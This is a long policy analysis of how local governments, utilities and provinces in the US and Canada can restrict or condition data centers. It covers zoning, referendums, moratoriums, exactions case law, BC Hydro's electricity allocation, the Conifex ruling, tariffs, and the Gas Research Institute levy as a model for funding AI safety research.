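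A planning commission usually holds the first public hearing, but it normally only advises the elected council or county board. Fort Worth's zoning commission voted narrowly against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. Residents come closest to a veto when the elected body votes, because it can refuse the project or attach conditions. Builders who expect to lose often withdraw before the vote. Tract dropped a $14 billion plan near Phoenix in 2024 after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land.

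An approved building still needs a site plan and often a substation. In Fairfax County, Virginia, opponents of one data center turned to fighting its power lines after the county board gave the building initial approval. Neighbors can also sue, usually over procedure. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning for a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not advertised its hearings properly. Builders can sue over refusals, as they did in Saline Township.

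In many places, voters can petition for a referendum on a rezoning if they follow the rules exactly. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records several attempts. Opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures and collected 21,029. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal description of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a data center's tax incentive could not be put to a referendum.

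Voters can also replace officials. Residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, residents recalled two port officials, and the new board canceled a $100 million project.

The federal government has little part in these decisions. No federal agency licenses data centers as such, although federal regulators do license nuclear plants and certify interstate gas pipelines. A data center on private land needs a federal permit only in certain circumstances, such as when construction would fill protected wetlands. Even the air permits for backup generators usually come from state agencies.

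A president who favors data centers has few ways to overrule a county. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up reviews of projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and in December 2026 he signed a law streamlining federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, still expects states and localities to keep most of the decisions. The main exception is federal land, such as the Energy Department's sixteen sites, where local zoning has much less force. State legislatures threaten local control more than the federal government does. West Virginia has already barred any local ordinance that limits "high impact" data centers.

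### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Nearly all went against data centers. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

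Other totals differ, mainly because they cover different dates. Ballotpedia also listed 41 measures for that day. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted 47 for the whole year up to November 4, of which 46 favored tighter control. Hunter gives 47 measures for November 3 alone, also with 46 results against data centers, so that total probably includes votes from earlier in the year.

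These results combine votes on proposed restrictions with votes on measures that would have allowed or encouraged data centers. By Hunter's count, voters passed 33 of the 34 restrictions and defeated all 13 of the other measures, which won 20.2% of the vote on average.

Voters in two Kansas communities prohibited large data centers, and voters in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from companies that receive tax incentives. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Redbud Consulting's results tracker, includes bans, megawatt limits, zoning referendums, agreements with builders, voter-approval rules and advisory questions. None of its categories concerns AI models or research.

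A vote that April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was more directly connected to an AI developer's own project than most. OpenAI and Oracle will operate a campus in the city, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. Two thirds of voters approved a rule requiring the city to hold a public vote before creating a special tax district worth $10 million or more. The rule gives residents a say in how the city finances future projects, but it doesn't give them a say in what OpenAI does with its computers.

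Voters also gave mostly local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among them, along with the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure.

### Moratoriums

Local governments usually adopt a moratorium to give themselves time to write permanent rules. DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, paused decisions on rezonings, building permits and business licenses for data centers for 100 days in 2025. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, state law nearly always requires the government to find that it needs the time to study effects or finish new rules, set a definite end date, define the scope without discrimination and have a valid public purpose. Where state law sets a maximum length, the limit is often one year.

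Courts in Pennsylvania and Virginia have ruled that local governments lack the power to impose moratoriums. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause applications after hearing doubts about their authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). Careless drafting creates further risks. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, including some on solar, wind and battery projects, and found that 59% did not define the use they were halting.

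Hunter reports that a University of Virginia laboratory found more than 300 local data-center moratoriums in force in 45 states in early November 2026. The most common length was one year among the 126 moratoriums whose length the laboratory reviewed, and local governments had extended at least 25. Monthly adoptions peaked at 73 in June and fell to 28 in September.

Some published totals are smaller because they count different things. As of August, the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a data center moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The list was not exhaustive. Bommarito's count of 222 moratoriums, as of April, includes those on solar, wind and battery projects.

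These moratoriums have stopped little construction relative to their number. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, checked each project and expected moratoriums to delay only three. The three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The figure excludes a state-level pause in Texas. Most of the local pauses did not cover a project's site or permit, or did not overlap with its timeline.

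Part of the reason is that many places acted before anyone wanted to build there. Boise, Idaho, adopted its moratorium before receiving any applications for the "mega data centers" it covered. A builder facing a ban can also move to the next county. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are most common in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going elsewhere.

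A moratorium can lead to a permanent restriction. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. In 2026, New York became the first state to impose a pause, stopping state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that such pauses are useful only if officials use them to gather data and negotiate with companies and residents. Many local moratoriums will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, so it should soon be clearer how many places used them this way.

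### How much construction has opposition stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that advises clients on political risks to data centers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The table combines Data Center Watch's first survey, its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and its *Q1 2026* with later numbers from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

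| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | Not given as a total | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the builder withdraws in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition disrupts the schedule but the builder is still seeking approval. Delayed projects account for $46 billion of the first total and blocked projects for $18 billion.

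Tract's plan near Phoenix accounts for $14 billion of that $18 billion. Three months after withdrawing it, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the original as blocked because it treats a new site as a separate project. That method is reasonable for measuring the effect on a neighborhood, but it is of little use for estimating how much computing power the country will have. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple, because utilities, infrastructure and the market also contribute.

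Relae, a climate consultancy, counts only projects that community opposition stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at about $64 billion. Neither these figures nor Data Center Watch's link the cancelled projects to the AI developers that might have rented them, so they cannot show whether any research slowed down.

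### What builders have agreed to

Local governments often get more from a project by approving it with conditions than by refusing it. They can write the conditions into a permit, a tax deal or a settlement. Builders can also sign a community benefits agreement, a contract that promises specified benefits to local groups or a local government. These conditions and agreements have covered much the same subjects in different places.

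- **Noise and appearance.** The settlement over OpenAI and Oracle's site in Saline Township limits noise at the property line. In Henrico County, Virginia, a builder came back with a smaller, single-story design farther from homes after residents objected to the first.
- **Water.** The Saline settlement requires cooling that reuses water in a closed loop. Marana does not let data centers use the town's drinking water for cooling.
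- **Money.** The builder in Saline promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund.
- **Jobs.** Virginia generally requires at least 50 new jobs and $150 million of investment before it exempts a data center from sales tax.
- **Disclosure.** Marana requires builders to report how much electricity they expect to use and where their water will come from.

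None of these terms covers what the computers are used for, and there seems to be no public data-center permit or agreement that does. Disclosure terms come closest, because a county that can ask how much electricity a site uses might also ask how much of it goes to training models, though the builder may not know.

### The exactions rule

A county that wanted more than this would run into a constitutional limit on exactions, which are demands a public authority makes of a landowner in return for a building permit. The Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and the Supreme Court does not want them to avoid paying by withholding permits.

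The rule comes from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), which held that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus", or real connection, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit. The Nollan family wanted to replace a bungalow on the California coast with a larger house, and the commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their beach. The commission's reason was that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court ruled for the family because a path for people already on the beach does nothing for people on the road who cannot see the sea.

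*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand from a permit applicant. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge a plumbing-supply store in Oregon, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land for drainage and a bicycle path. Both demands were related to the project, since a bigger store brings more traffic and a paved parking lot increases runoff. But the city had shown only that the path could offset some of the traffic. The Court held that a government must find in each case that its demand is roughly proportional to the project's impact.

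The Court later applied both tests to demands for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), it ruled unanimously that the tests also cover conditions set by legislation. George Sheetz had paid a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated house on his land. The county took the fee from a schedule that ignored how much traffic the house would cause. The Court left open how closely a fee for a whole class of buildings must match the impact of each one.

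Suppose a county approves a 200-megawatt data center on the unusual condition that any tenant training AI models there use 10% of its computing power at the site for safety research. AI data centers cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the county would be directing the use of about $1 billion worth of buildings and equipment.

The condition would probably fail the Nollan test. The county could refuse the permit because of noise, water use or traffic, and safety research reduces none of them. The county's best reply would be that dangerous models are also an impact of the project, but the tenant could train the same models elsewhere, and the people at risk would be no more likely to live in that county than anywhere else. The county would also have trouble with Dolan, because it would need evidence for 10% rather than 2% or 30%, and nobody knows how to measure the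 risk from a building's future experiments.

The county might argue that it was only regulating how the owner uses the property, not taking it. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2015 about a rule requiring builders to sell some homes at affordable prices. If a court agreed, the exactions rule would not apply, but the county would still need authority under state zoning law. That law generally lets a county regulate the use of land and its effects on the surroundings, which is very different from managing a tenant's research program.

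Even if the condition survived in court, it might not change much. A developer with many sites could meet it by moving existing safety work to this site. If the site held a tenth of the developer's computing power, 10% of the site's share would be 1% of the total, well below the 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026.

A builder could voluntarily offer such a term in a contract, and would then have to write it into the tenant's lease. A city selling its own land would also have more freedom to ask for one, because nobody has a right to buy that land. In either case, the tenant would have to want the site enough to accept the term.

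### Adding a clause about untested models

Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have suggested using local data-center bans to start public discussion of AI models. A sympathetic county commissioner already drafting such a ban would add a clause forbidding AI companies from releasing untested models in the county. Supporters expect opponents to call this a matter for the state, and they would welcome the argument because it would make people think about what counts as an untested model. They would also propose ballot measures for the same purpose, since even a losing measure reaches many voters.

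The clause would probably have little legal effect. It covers only the release of products, so a developer could still train and test any model. The county would also have to define an untested model, and many local governments have failed to define even a data center. The clause puts the ban itself at some risk by giving builders another reason to sue, although a court might strike down only the clause. Many states also limit a ballot initiative to one subject.

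Critics also argue that moving a data center elsewhere helps the people who objected to its noise but does nothing for those who fear what AI may do to the world. The move may even increase the danger if the new location has weaker laws. Supporters can answer that they want attention and allies more than a working county rule. That is a reason to campaign alongside the neighbors, but the neighbors would bear the legal risk of a clause that has little to do with their complaint.

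### Cambridge and Alameda

Local governments have occasionally restricted research itself. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted only the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, after Harvard planned to build a laboratory for this work. The halt was meant to last three months, but the city council extended it. The city also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but nobody who did this kind of research. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides.

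In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work resume under federal safety guidelines with some additional precautions. The council passed an ordinance to that effect the next month, banning experiments that needed the highest level of containment and creating a local committee to oversee the rest. Cambridge had used a temporary veto to work out conditions for the research, and scientists still chose their own questions. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took an insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. But the rules did not drive the field away, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

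In April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to learn how the particles spread, as a step toward brightening clouds to reflect more sunlight. City officials, who had not known about the experiment beforehand, ordered it to stop. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to the community, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume. The city had power over the experiment partly because it leased the museum its berth, and officials said the experiment broke the lease.

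Both councils could identify a particular experiment and site, with a substance that might drift or escape into the neighborhood. An AI experiment is much harder for a city to act on, because officials cannot see it from outside and the tenant can move it to another state without moving any equipment. Cities would have much more power over AI research that involved a physical laboratory. For example, a company that wanted AI agents to run recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge would still need the city's permission.

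## Grid connections and the allocation of electricity

A data center with all its building permits still needs electricity, and a utility usually has less freedom to refuse it than a county board does. The utility must generally serve everyone who applies and pays, in the order they apply. Several Canadian provinces have changed this for data centers and now choose which projects get power. If a public body can rank data centers by the jobs they create, it might also be able to rank them by the research they do, though the law makes ranking by research much harder.

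### The normal route

Most large utilities in North America connect new customers in roughly the same way. *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, a 2025 decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, describes the steps at BC Hydro, a publicly owned utility that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity.

1. The builder submits an interconnection request and joins a queue.
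2. In a system impact study, engineers work out whether the existing grid can carry the new load.
3. In a facilities study, they design and price the equipment that the connection needs.
4. The utility builds the connection and supplies power at prices that a regulator has already approved.

The builder signs an agreement with BC Hydro at each stage, and the process can be slow. The forestry company Conifex applied in April 2022 to connect two 150-megawatt computing sites, and BC Hydro aimed to finish the first reports by the end of April 2023. The queue is first come, first served, but projects can overtake one that stalls, and a builder that changes its plans may lose its place.

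Engineers assessing a grid connection need to know how much power the site will draw, where and when, but not what its computers will be doing.

### The duty to serve

Canadian courts explain utility law as a bargain called the "regulatory compact". A utility gets the exclusive right to sell electricity in its territory, at prices that let its investors earn a fair return. In exchange, it accepts a legal duty to serve every customer in the territory on reasonable terms. In British Columbia, a utility must connect any premises within 200 meters of one of its supply lines if the owner asks, unless the BC Utilities Commission excuses it after a hearing. American utilities have similar duties under state law.

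The utility also must not practice undue discrimination, which means treating similar customers differently without a reason the law accepts. In 1893 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Toronto for denying federal buildings a water discount that other customers received. In 1907 it ruled against Hamilton for charging distilleries more for water than other businesses. In 1951 a court struck down a decision by the city of Cornwall, Ontario, to cut off water to a plant that processed animal remains because the public objected to the smell. The plant had paid its water bill, and the law allowed disconnection only for nonpayment.

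These rules protect AI developers too. If residents persuaded a utility to refuse a data center because they feared the tenant's research, the builder could complain to the regulator and would probably win. Giving some kinds of computing priority for electricity therefore requires an exception to the duty to serve, and usually a new law.

### British Columbia's competition

In November 2025 British Columbia's legislature passed a law that lets the province ration electricity to AI and data centers. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* explains that they need electricity on a scale and schedule that BC Hydro would struggle to meet, and that they bring limited benefits compared with mining or oil and gas. Mines, sawmills and factories can still connect under the old rules.

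For two years from February 2026, BC Hydro can offer 300 megawatts to AI data centers and 100 megawatts to other data centers. AI projects can also use whatever the other data centers leave unused. No project can have more than 145 megawatts, and both totals fall by half for the following year, according to *Data centre regulation in British Columbia*, by the Canadian law firm BLG. These are small amounts for the industry. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus would need more than three times the whole AI allocation.

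Data centers of 10 megawatts or more have to compete for this power under BC Hydro's rules (BC Hydro, 2026). An applicant first had to show that it had enough money and agree to pay at least 10% more than the normal price. It also had to let BC Hydro cut at least a tenth of its load on 24 hours' notice, for at least 144 hours a year, without compensation. Applicants that passed paid for a feasibility study and could then improve their offers. BC Hydro scored the final applications out of 100.

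| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro, including revenue | 30 |
| Data sovereignty | 30 |
| Jobs, training and other benefits to communities and the province | 20 |
| Environment, including efficient use of power and water | 10 |
| Benefits to and effects on First Nations | 10 |

Losing projects leave the connection queue or never enter it. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* gave mid-September 2026 as the target for telling applicants the outcome, but any public record of which projects won is hard to find.

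The sovereignty points depend partly on where the applicant company was formed and how much control foreigners have over it. An American developer would probably score badly on them. The competition could therefore affect which AI companies get computing power in British Columbia, but it awards no points for what those companies study.

The province could add a criterion for research, but scoring bids is a weak way to obtain research. If safety research were worth 10 points, a bidder with no interest in safety could try to make up the difference by offering a higher price. Enforcing a promise to do research would also be difficult. Applicants pay a deposit of 25,000 Canadian dollars per megawatt, or C$3.6 million for the largest project allowed, but BC Hydro returns it 30 business days after the power supply starts, about when the research would begin. The promise would need a contract that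 lasted as long as the power supply, with regular reports and penalties.

### Quebec and New Brunswick

Since 2023, utilities in Quebec have needed a minister's approval to supply new projects of 5 megawatts or more. In the first round, the government approved 11 projects totaling 956 megawatts, about 4% of the roughly 24,000 megawatts that companies requested.

BLG's *Data centre regulation in Québec* describes how the selection works now. Officials and Hydro-Québec, the public utility, compare applications by their benefit per megawatt. They consider jobs, investment, environmental and social effects, and whether the project will reuse its waste heat. The minister can refuse an application, defer it, or give preliminary approval with conditions. The final authorization can include binding commitments to deliver economic or environmental benefits by set dates.

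Those commitments are probably the best existing model for a condition on research, because they continue after the project has been allocated electricity. But it is hard to choose projects by their expected benefits, even when the benefits are as ordinary as factory jobs. One of the largest allocations in the first round went to a battery plant planned by Northvolt, a Swedish company that went bankrupt in 2025. A minister would have less evidence for predicting the value of a research program.

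New Brunswick published its data centre policy on November 19, 2026, and will reject projects that do not follow it (The Canadian Press, *New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects*, 2026). The policy's five-part test also applies to projects already under review (Kervin, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*, 2026). The draft released for public comment in September would have required projects to pay the costs they create, use energy, water and land responsibly, bring measurable local benefits, limit environmental harm, and support national goals for data sovereignty and AI (Morgan, *Province seeks public input on creation of data centre policy*). The final policy also allows municipalities to negotiate benefits for themselves.

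Only the last item in the draft concerns AI itself. The minister responsible, Jean-Claude D'Amours, linked the policy to "sovereign Canadian artificial intelligence", a goal about who owns and controls AI. A Canadian company's advertising system might serve that goal better than a foreign developer's most useful safety project.

### Conifex v. British Columbia

The main Canadian ruling on choosing among electricity users concerns cryptocurrency. Conifex planned to use its two 150-megawatt sites first for cryptocurrency mining and later to serve AI companies. By 2022 miners had asked BC Hydro for far more electricity than it had planned to supply. That December the provincial cabinet ordered the utilities commission to suspend BC Hydro's duty to serve new mining projects for 18 months. BC Hydro removed both Conifex sites from its connection queue.

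Conifex argued that the order discriminated against it because of what it wanted the electricity for. The company said cost could not justify the order, because its sites could not cost other customers anything. Under BC Hydro's rules, industrial customers already pay for their own connections, and BC Hydro doesn't have to connect them if the system cannot carry the load.

Three appeal judges ruled unanimously against Conifex in March 2025, and they gave two separate grounds.

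The first concerned how miners use electricity. The law requires equal treatment only for customers in "substantially similar" circumstances. The utilities commission had rejected a discount for people on low incomes because it depended on who the customers were. But it had approved a special price for ships that plug in while in port, because they form a class of customer with distinctive features. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia thought cabinet could reasonably see miners as such a class too. Mining computers run almost constantly and use enormous amounts of power. Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest customer site.

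That also answered Conifex's point about paying its own way. The company would have paid for its grid connection, but BC Hydro might still have had to find much more electricity, which could have raised prices for everyone.

The second ground was cabinet's own authority under section 3 of British Columbia's Utilities Commission Act, which lets cabinet direct the commission to use any of its powers. The judges held that cabinet can do this for wider policy reasons than the commission may consider, as long as the order fits the broad purposes of the act. Cabinet could also skip the hearing that the commission would have had to hold. This gives elected politicians more control but leaves the public less chance to be heard before a decision is made.

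The judges considered only whether cabinet had interpreted its powers reasonably, not whether the pause was wise or whether the commission would have been right to impose it after a hearing.

### Could a utility choose by research purpose?

Suppose British Columbia wanted to put a data center that does AI safety research ahead of one that trains models to break into computer networks. The first ground in Conifex would be little help, since both sites could draw power in the same way. In May 2024, for example, Conifex told BC Hydro that it now wanted to serve AI clients instead of mining cryptocurrency, and that its connection requests did not need to change. A province that refused power to the second data center because it disapproved of the research would be in much the same position as Cornwall with its smelly factory.

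A utility might have a better case for treating the training of models differently from their use by customers, because the two use electricity differently. Large training runs can make a site's demand rise and fall abruptly, which can cause problems on the grid, but a developer can also pause them more easily in a shortage. These differences would not give a utility a basis for distinguishing one research question from another.

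The second ground gives cabinet more room, though perhaps not enough. The judges described the act as a law for meeting the public's energy needs in line with government energy policy. Cabinet could plausibly say that scarce electricity should go where it brings the most jobs, but it would find it much harder to justify ranking AI experiments by danger as a matter of energy policy.

A legislature could remove most of this doubt by writing research into the law. British Columbia has moved some way in this direction with a 2026 regulation that defines AI data centers by what they use electricity for. A data center qualifies if AI work takes at least 10% of its power, and an existing data center may have to compete for electricity if it changes its end use. Alberta has also given itself flexible powers. *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development*, by the law firm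 Bennett Jones, explains that the province's Bill 8 would let a minister define classes of data centers and regulate how each class connects to the grid.

In principle, one of those classes could be "data centers for safety research". Inspectors would then need to see what jobs the chips were running and decide which counted as safety research, despite its overlap with capabilities research. Once the utility had built the connection, a developer could also change its experiments in an afternoon.

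Much of Conifex depends on Canadian statutes and institutions. British Columbia owns BC Hydro, whereas private companies supply most American customers. American governors generally have no equivalent of section 3, and state utility commissions usually have to hold hearings and support their decisions with evidence. An American state that awarded points for local ownership, as British Columbia does, could also face a claim that it was discriminating against interstate commerce.

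The first ground would carry over more easily, because American law also lets utilities treat customers differently when their costs or risks differ. In 2020 a federal court upheld a higher electricity price for cryptocurrency miners in Grant County, Washington. The county's public utility had argued that mining was a risky business that might not last as long as the equipment built to serve it. A utility could make the same argument about a speculative AI company, but could not easily use it to distinguish between research projects at a large company.

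### Large-load tariffs

American regulators have mostly responded to data centers by changing what the centers pay. A large-load tariff sets prices and contract terms for customers above a certain size. It is meant to keep other ratepayers from covering the cost when a utility builds expensive equipment for a data center that never opens or uses far less power than it requested.

Ohio's regulators approved a well-known tariff of this kind for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Companies must also prove that they can afford this, and they pay a fee if they leave early. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff took effect, presumably because requesting power that might not be needed had become expensive.

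Hydro-Québec charges large customers whose peak demand stays below 60% of the capacity they reserved. It has also proposed charging data centers about 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double the current rate for large users. Data-center operators planned to fight the proposal, and BLG expected a decision by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

These tariffs are among the most effective controls the public has over data centers. They can determine who pays for billions of dollars of equipment and can lead a company to reconsider where it builds. But the charges depend on metered use and contract terms, so a developer owes the same amount whether its chips are training a model to find new drugs or to write advertisements.

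Requirements to cut demand affect research slightly more directly, because a developer may choose to pause experiments rather than turn away customers. Google agreed in 2025 to reduce machine-learning work at some of its data centers when two American utilities need the power. But the effect is small. In British Columbia, the minimum cut is a tenth of the load for 144 hours, which would reduce a data center's electricity use over a year by about 0.16%.

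### The 2026 pledges

In early 2026, AI companies promised not to raise other people's electricity bills. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in January. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover price increases the data centers cause for consumers. In March, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House.

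Canada's federal government obtained similar promises from 23 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed its data-center principles, according to HRD's *Ottawa announces Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles*. The companies are to bring lasting benefits to host communities, use less water and avoid shifting electricity costs to ratepayers (w.media, *Canada introduces national rules for data center development*, 2026). The principles also call for early and open engagement with communities, but the government drafted them without consulting the public directly, as MacPherson (2026) points out in *No Public Input on Ottawa's Public Input Principles for Data Centre Development*.

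The pledges matter if companies keep them, and a regulator can make sure they do by writing the same terms into a tariff or a connection contract. The pledges cover power plants, grid equipment and prices, but not research. They may also make it harder to ask companies for anything else. Many people's strongest complaint about data centers is that they raise electricity bills, so a developer that resolves this complaint ends the opposition of many people who never had a view about its research.

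### Ways around a condition

A public body that controls electricity could try to bargain with a developer that needs it, by offering a grid connection on condition that the developer does certain research. How much the body could obtain depends on what other options the developer has.

The simplest alternative is to connect somewhere else. Private utilities earn a regulated return on the equipment they build, so they usually want large customers, and many state and local governments want the tax revenue. Demand can still exceed the available capacity. Alberta's grid operator limited large new projects to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028, and two projects took all of it, one taking 970 megawatts and the other 230. According to Blakes' *Connecting data centres to the grid*, the operator can also require municipal zoning approval before providing grid access, so a local refusal can hold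 up the connection as well as the building.

Strict conditions do not always drive companies away. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, told The Canadian Press that published rules make a province more attractive, because investors worry that a province without rules will introduce some halfway through a project. That is a good argument for clear conditions that are known in advance. A vague duty to do beneficial research would create the uncertainty that Daley thinks investors dislike.

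Developers can also build abroad, since training does not have to happen near customers. In 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with several partners. But American companies may need export licenses for the most advanced chips, they have to protect their models in another country, and the foreign government may want something in return. A developer probably wouldn't go to Abu Dhabi to escape a modest request from a utility commission in Ohio, but it would have more reason to if many American states made the same request.

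The third alternative is to generate power on site. *New Gas-Fired Power Plant in Alberta Will Serve Data Center Development* (Proctor, 2026) reports on a proposed 932-megawatt gas plant that would cost $3.2 billion. If its owners wanted to recover a tenth of that each year and the plant ran at 90% of its capacity, they would need to earn about $44 per megawatt-hour, plus the cost of gas. Gas turbines can take years to arrive, and the plant needs its own permits.

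Some governments encourage developers to supply their own power. The Government of Alberta's *Powering new pathways for data centres* presents Bill 8 as a way to get data centers to do this. Saskatchewan now requires new data centers to supply their own power and to be Canadian-owned, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026). Self-supply protects ratepayers but leaves governments with less leverage over developers, although Saskatchewan kept control over ownership by making it a condition of the policy as a whole.

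### How much a condition could extract

A rough calculation shows how strong the public's bargaining position is. Take a one-gigawatt campus that runs at 90% of full load.

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, or 7.9 terawatt-hours

Suppose the developer's best alternative is power that costs $30 more per megawatt-hour. Switching would cost it about $237 million more a year, so it would accept any condition costing up to that amount and leave if the cost were higher.

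The most that the public could ask for also depends on when the developer's alternative would open. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million in lost profit, an alternative that opens six months later would cost it $600 million. Spread over ten years, that adds $60 million a year to the most the public could ask for. An alternative that opens sooner would lower that maximum.

| The developer's alternative | Extra power cost per year | Effect of timing per year | Most a condition could cost |
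|---|---|---|---|
| $30 dearer, opens six months later | $237 million | +$60 million | $297 million |
| $30 dearer, opens at the same time | $237 million | None | $237 million |
| $30 dearer, opens a year sooner | $237 million | −$120 million | $117 million |

The last row could describe a developer that buys gas turbines because the utility has a long queue. A slow utility has less bargaining power than a fast one. If each month were worth $200 million instead of $100 million, the developer would do better to leave even with no condition attached, so the public would have no leverage to set one.

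These sums are large for a town, but not for an AI developer. If a $50 billion campus of this size costs $10 billion a year to own and run, $297 million is about 3% of that. The public could therefore ask for roughly 3% of the computing power if the research were worth nothing to the developer, and for more if the developer also benefited from it. But a developer will most readily promise research that it already intended to do, and such a promise would not change its research agenda.

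The limit also covers everything else the public wants from the project, including money. Hydro-Québec's proposed price is about C$65 per megawatt-hour above the current rate, which is well over US$30. A developer with the alternatives in the table would leave rather than pay it, even with no research condition attached. Any research condition also competes with lower bills, new substations and local jobs, and a utility commission whose job is to protect ratepayers will nearly always choose lower bills.

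A state that cared about research might also prefer the cash. With $297 million a year, it could pay researchers it chose itself, and it would not have to check how a developer used its chips.

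## Research levies, public grants and public computing

A state that wants money for research instead of a promise from a developer needs a way to raise the money and someone to choose the research. From 1978 to 2004, American gas customers paid for research through a small levy on the gas that interstate pipelines carried. Customers did not choose the projects, but a federal regulator reviewed the program, and customers who disliked it could object and sue.

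### The Gas Research Institute

Natural gas ran short in parts of the United States in the early 1970s, and federal regulators wanted more research on finding and saving it. No single company had much reason to pay for research that would help the whole industry. In June 1976 the regulator of interstate gas pipelines proposed letting pipeline companies recover their research contributions from customers. The industry incorporated the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in Illinois the next month. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took over as regulator in 1977.

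GRI, which had no laboratories, planned a research program and hired universities, laboratories and others to carry it out. By March 1979 it had 190 members, mostly local gas distributors, along with 28 interstate pipelines, according to Van Pelt (1981), in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC*. The pipelines added the same surcharge to every thousand cubic feet of gas and sent the money to GRI. The surcharge cost a typical gas-heated household about 60 cents in 1980.

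The surcharge grew from 0.12 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1978 to 1.51 cents in 1988. At first, 57% of the research money went to finding new supplies of gas (Edelstein, 2017, *History of U.S. Natural Gas R&D*), but by 1983 more than half went to appliances and other ways of using gas.

### What the regulator and the public could change

Each year the Gas Research Institute had to ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve its budget and a five-year plan. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Research and Development Committee* describes the review of the 1980 program.

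1. GRI filed its application.
2. FERC's staff and an advisory board at the Department of Energy each analyzed it.
3. State governments and a consumer group filed comments.
4. FERC approved the program with minor exceptions and set the surcharge at 0.48 cents, enough to raise about $55 million.

FERC's rules required evidence that a project had "a reasonable chance of benefitting the ratepayer in a reasonable period of time". The commission did not have to judge the science in detail. It could cut the total, and for 1988 it reduced GRI's requested surcharge from 1.59 cents to 1.51 cents and capped it at that level for the next four years.

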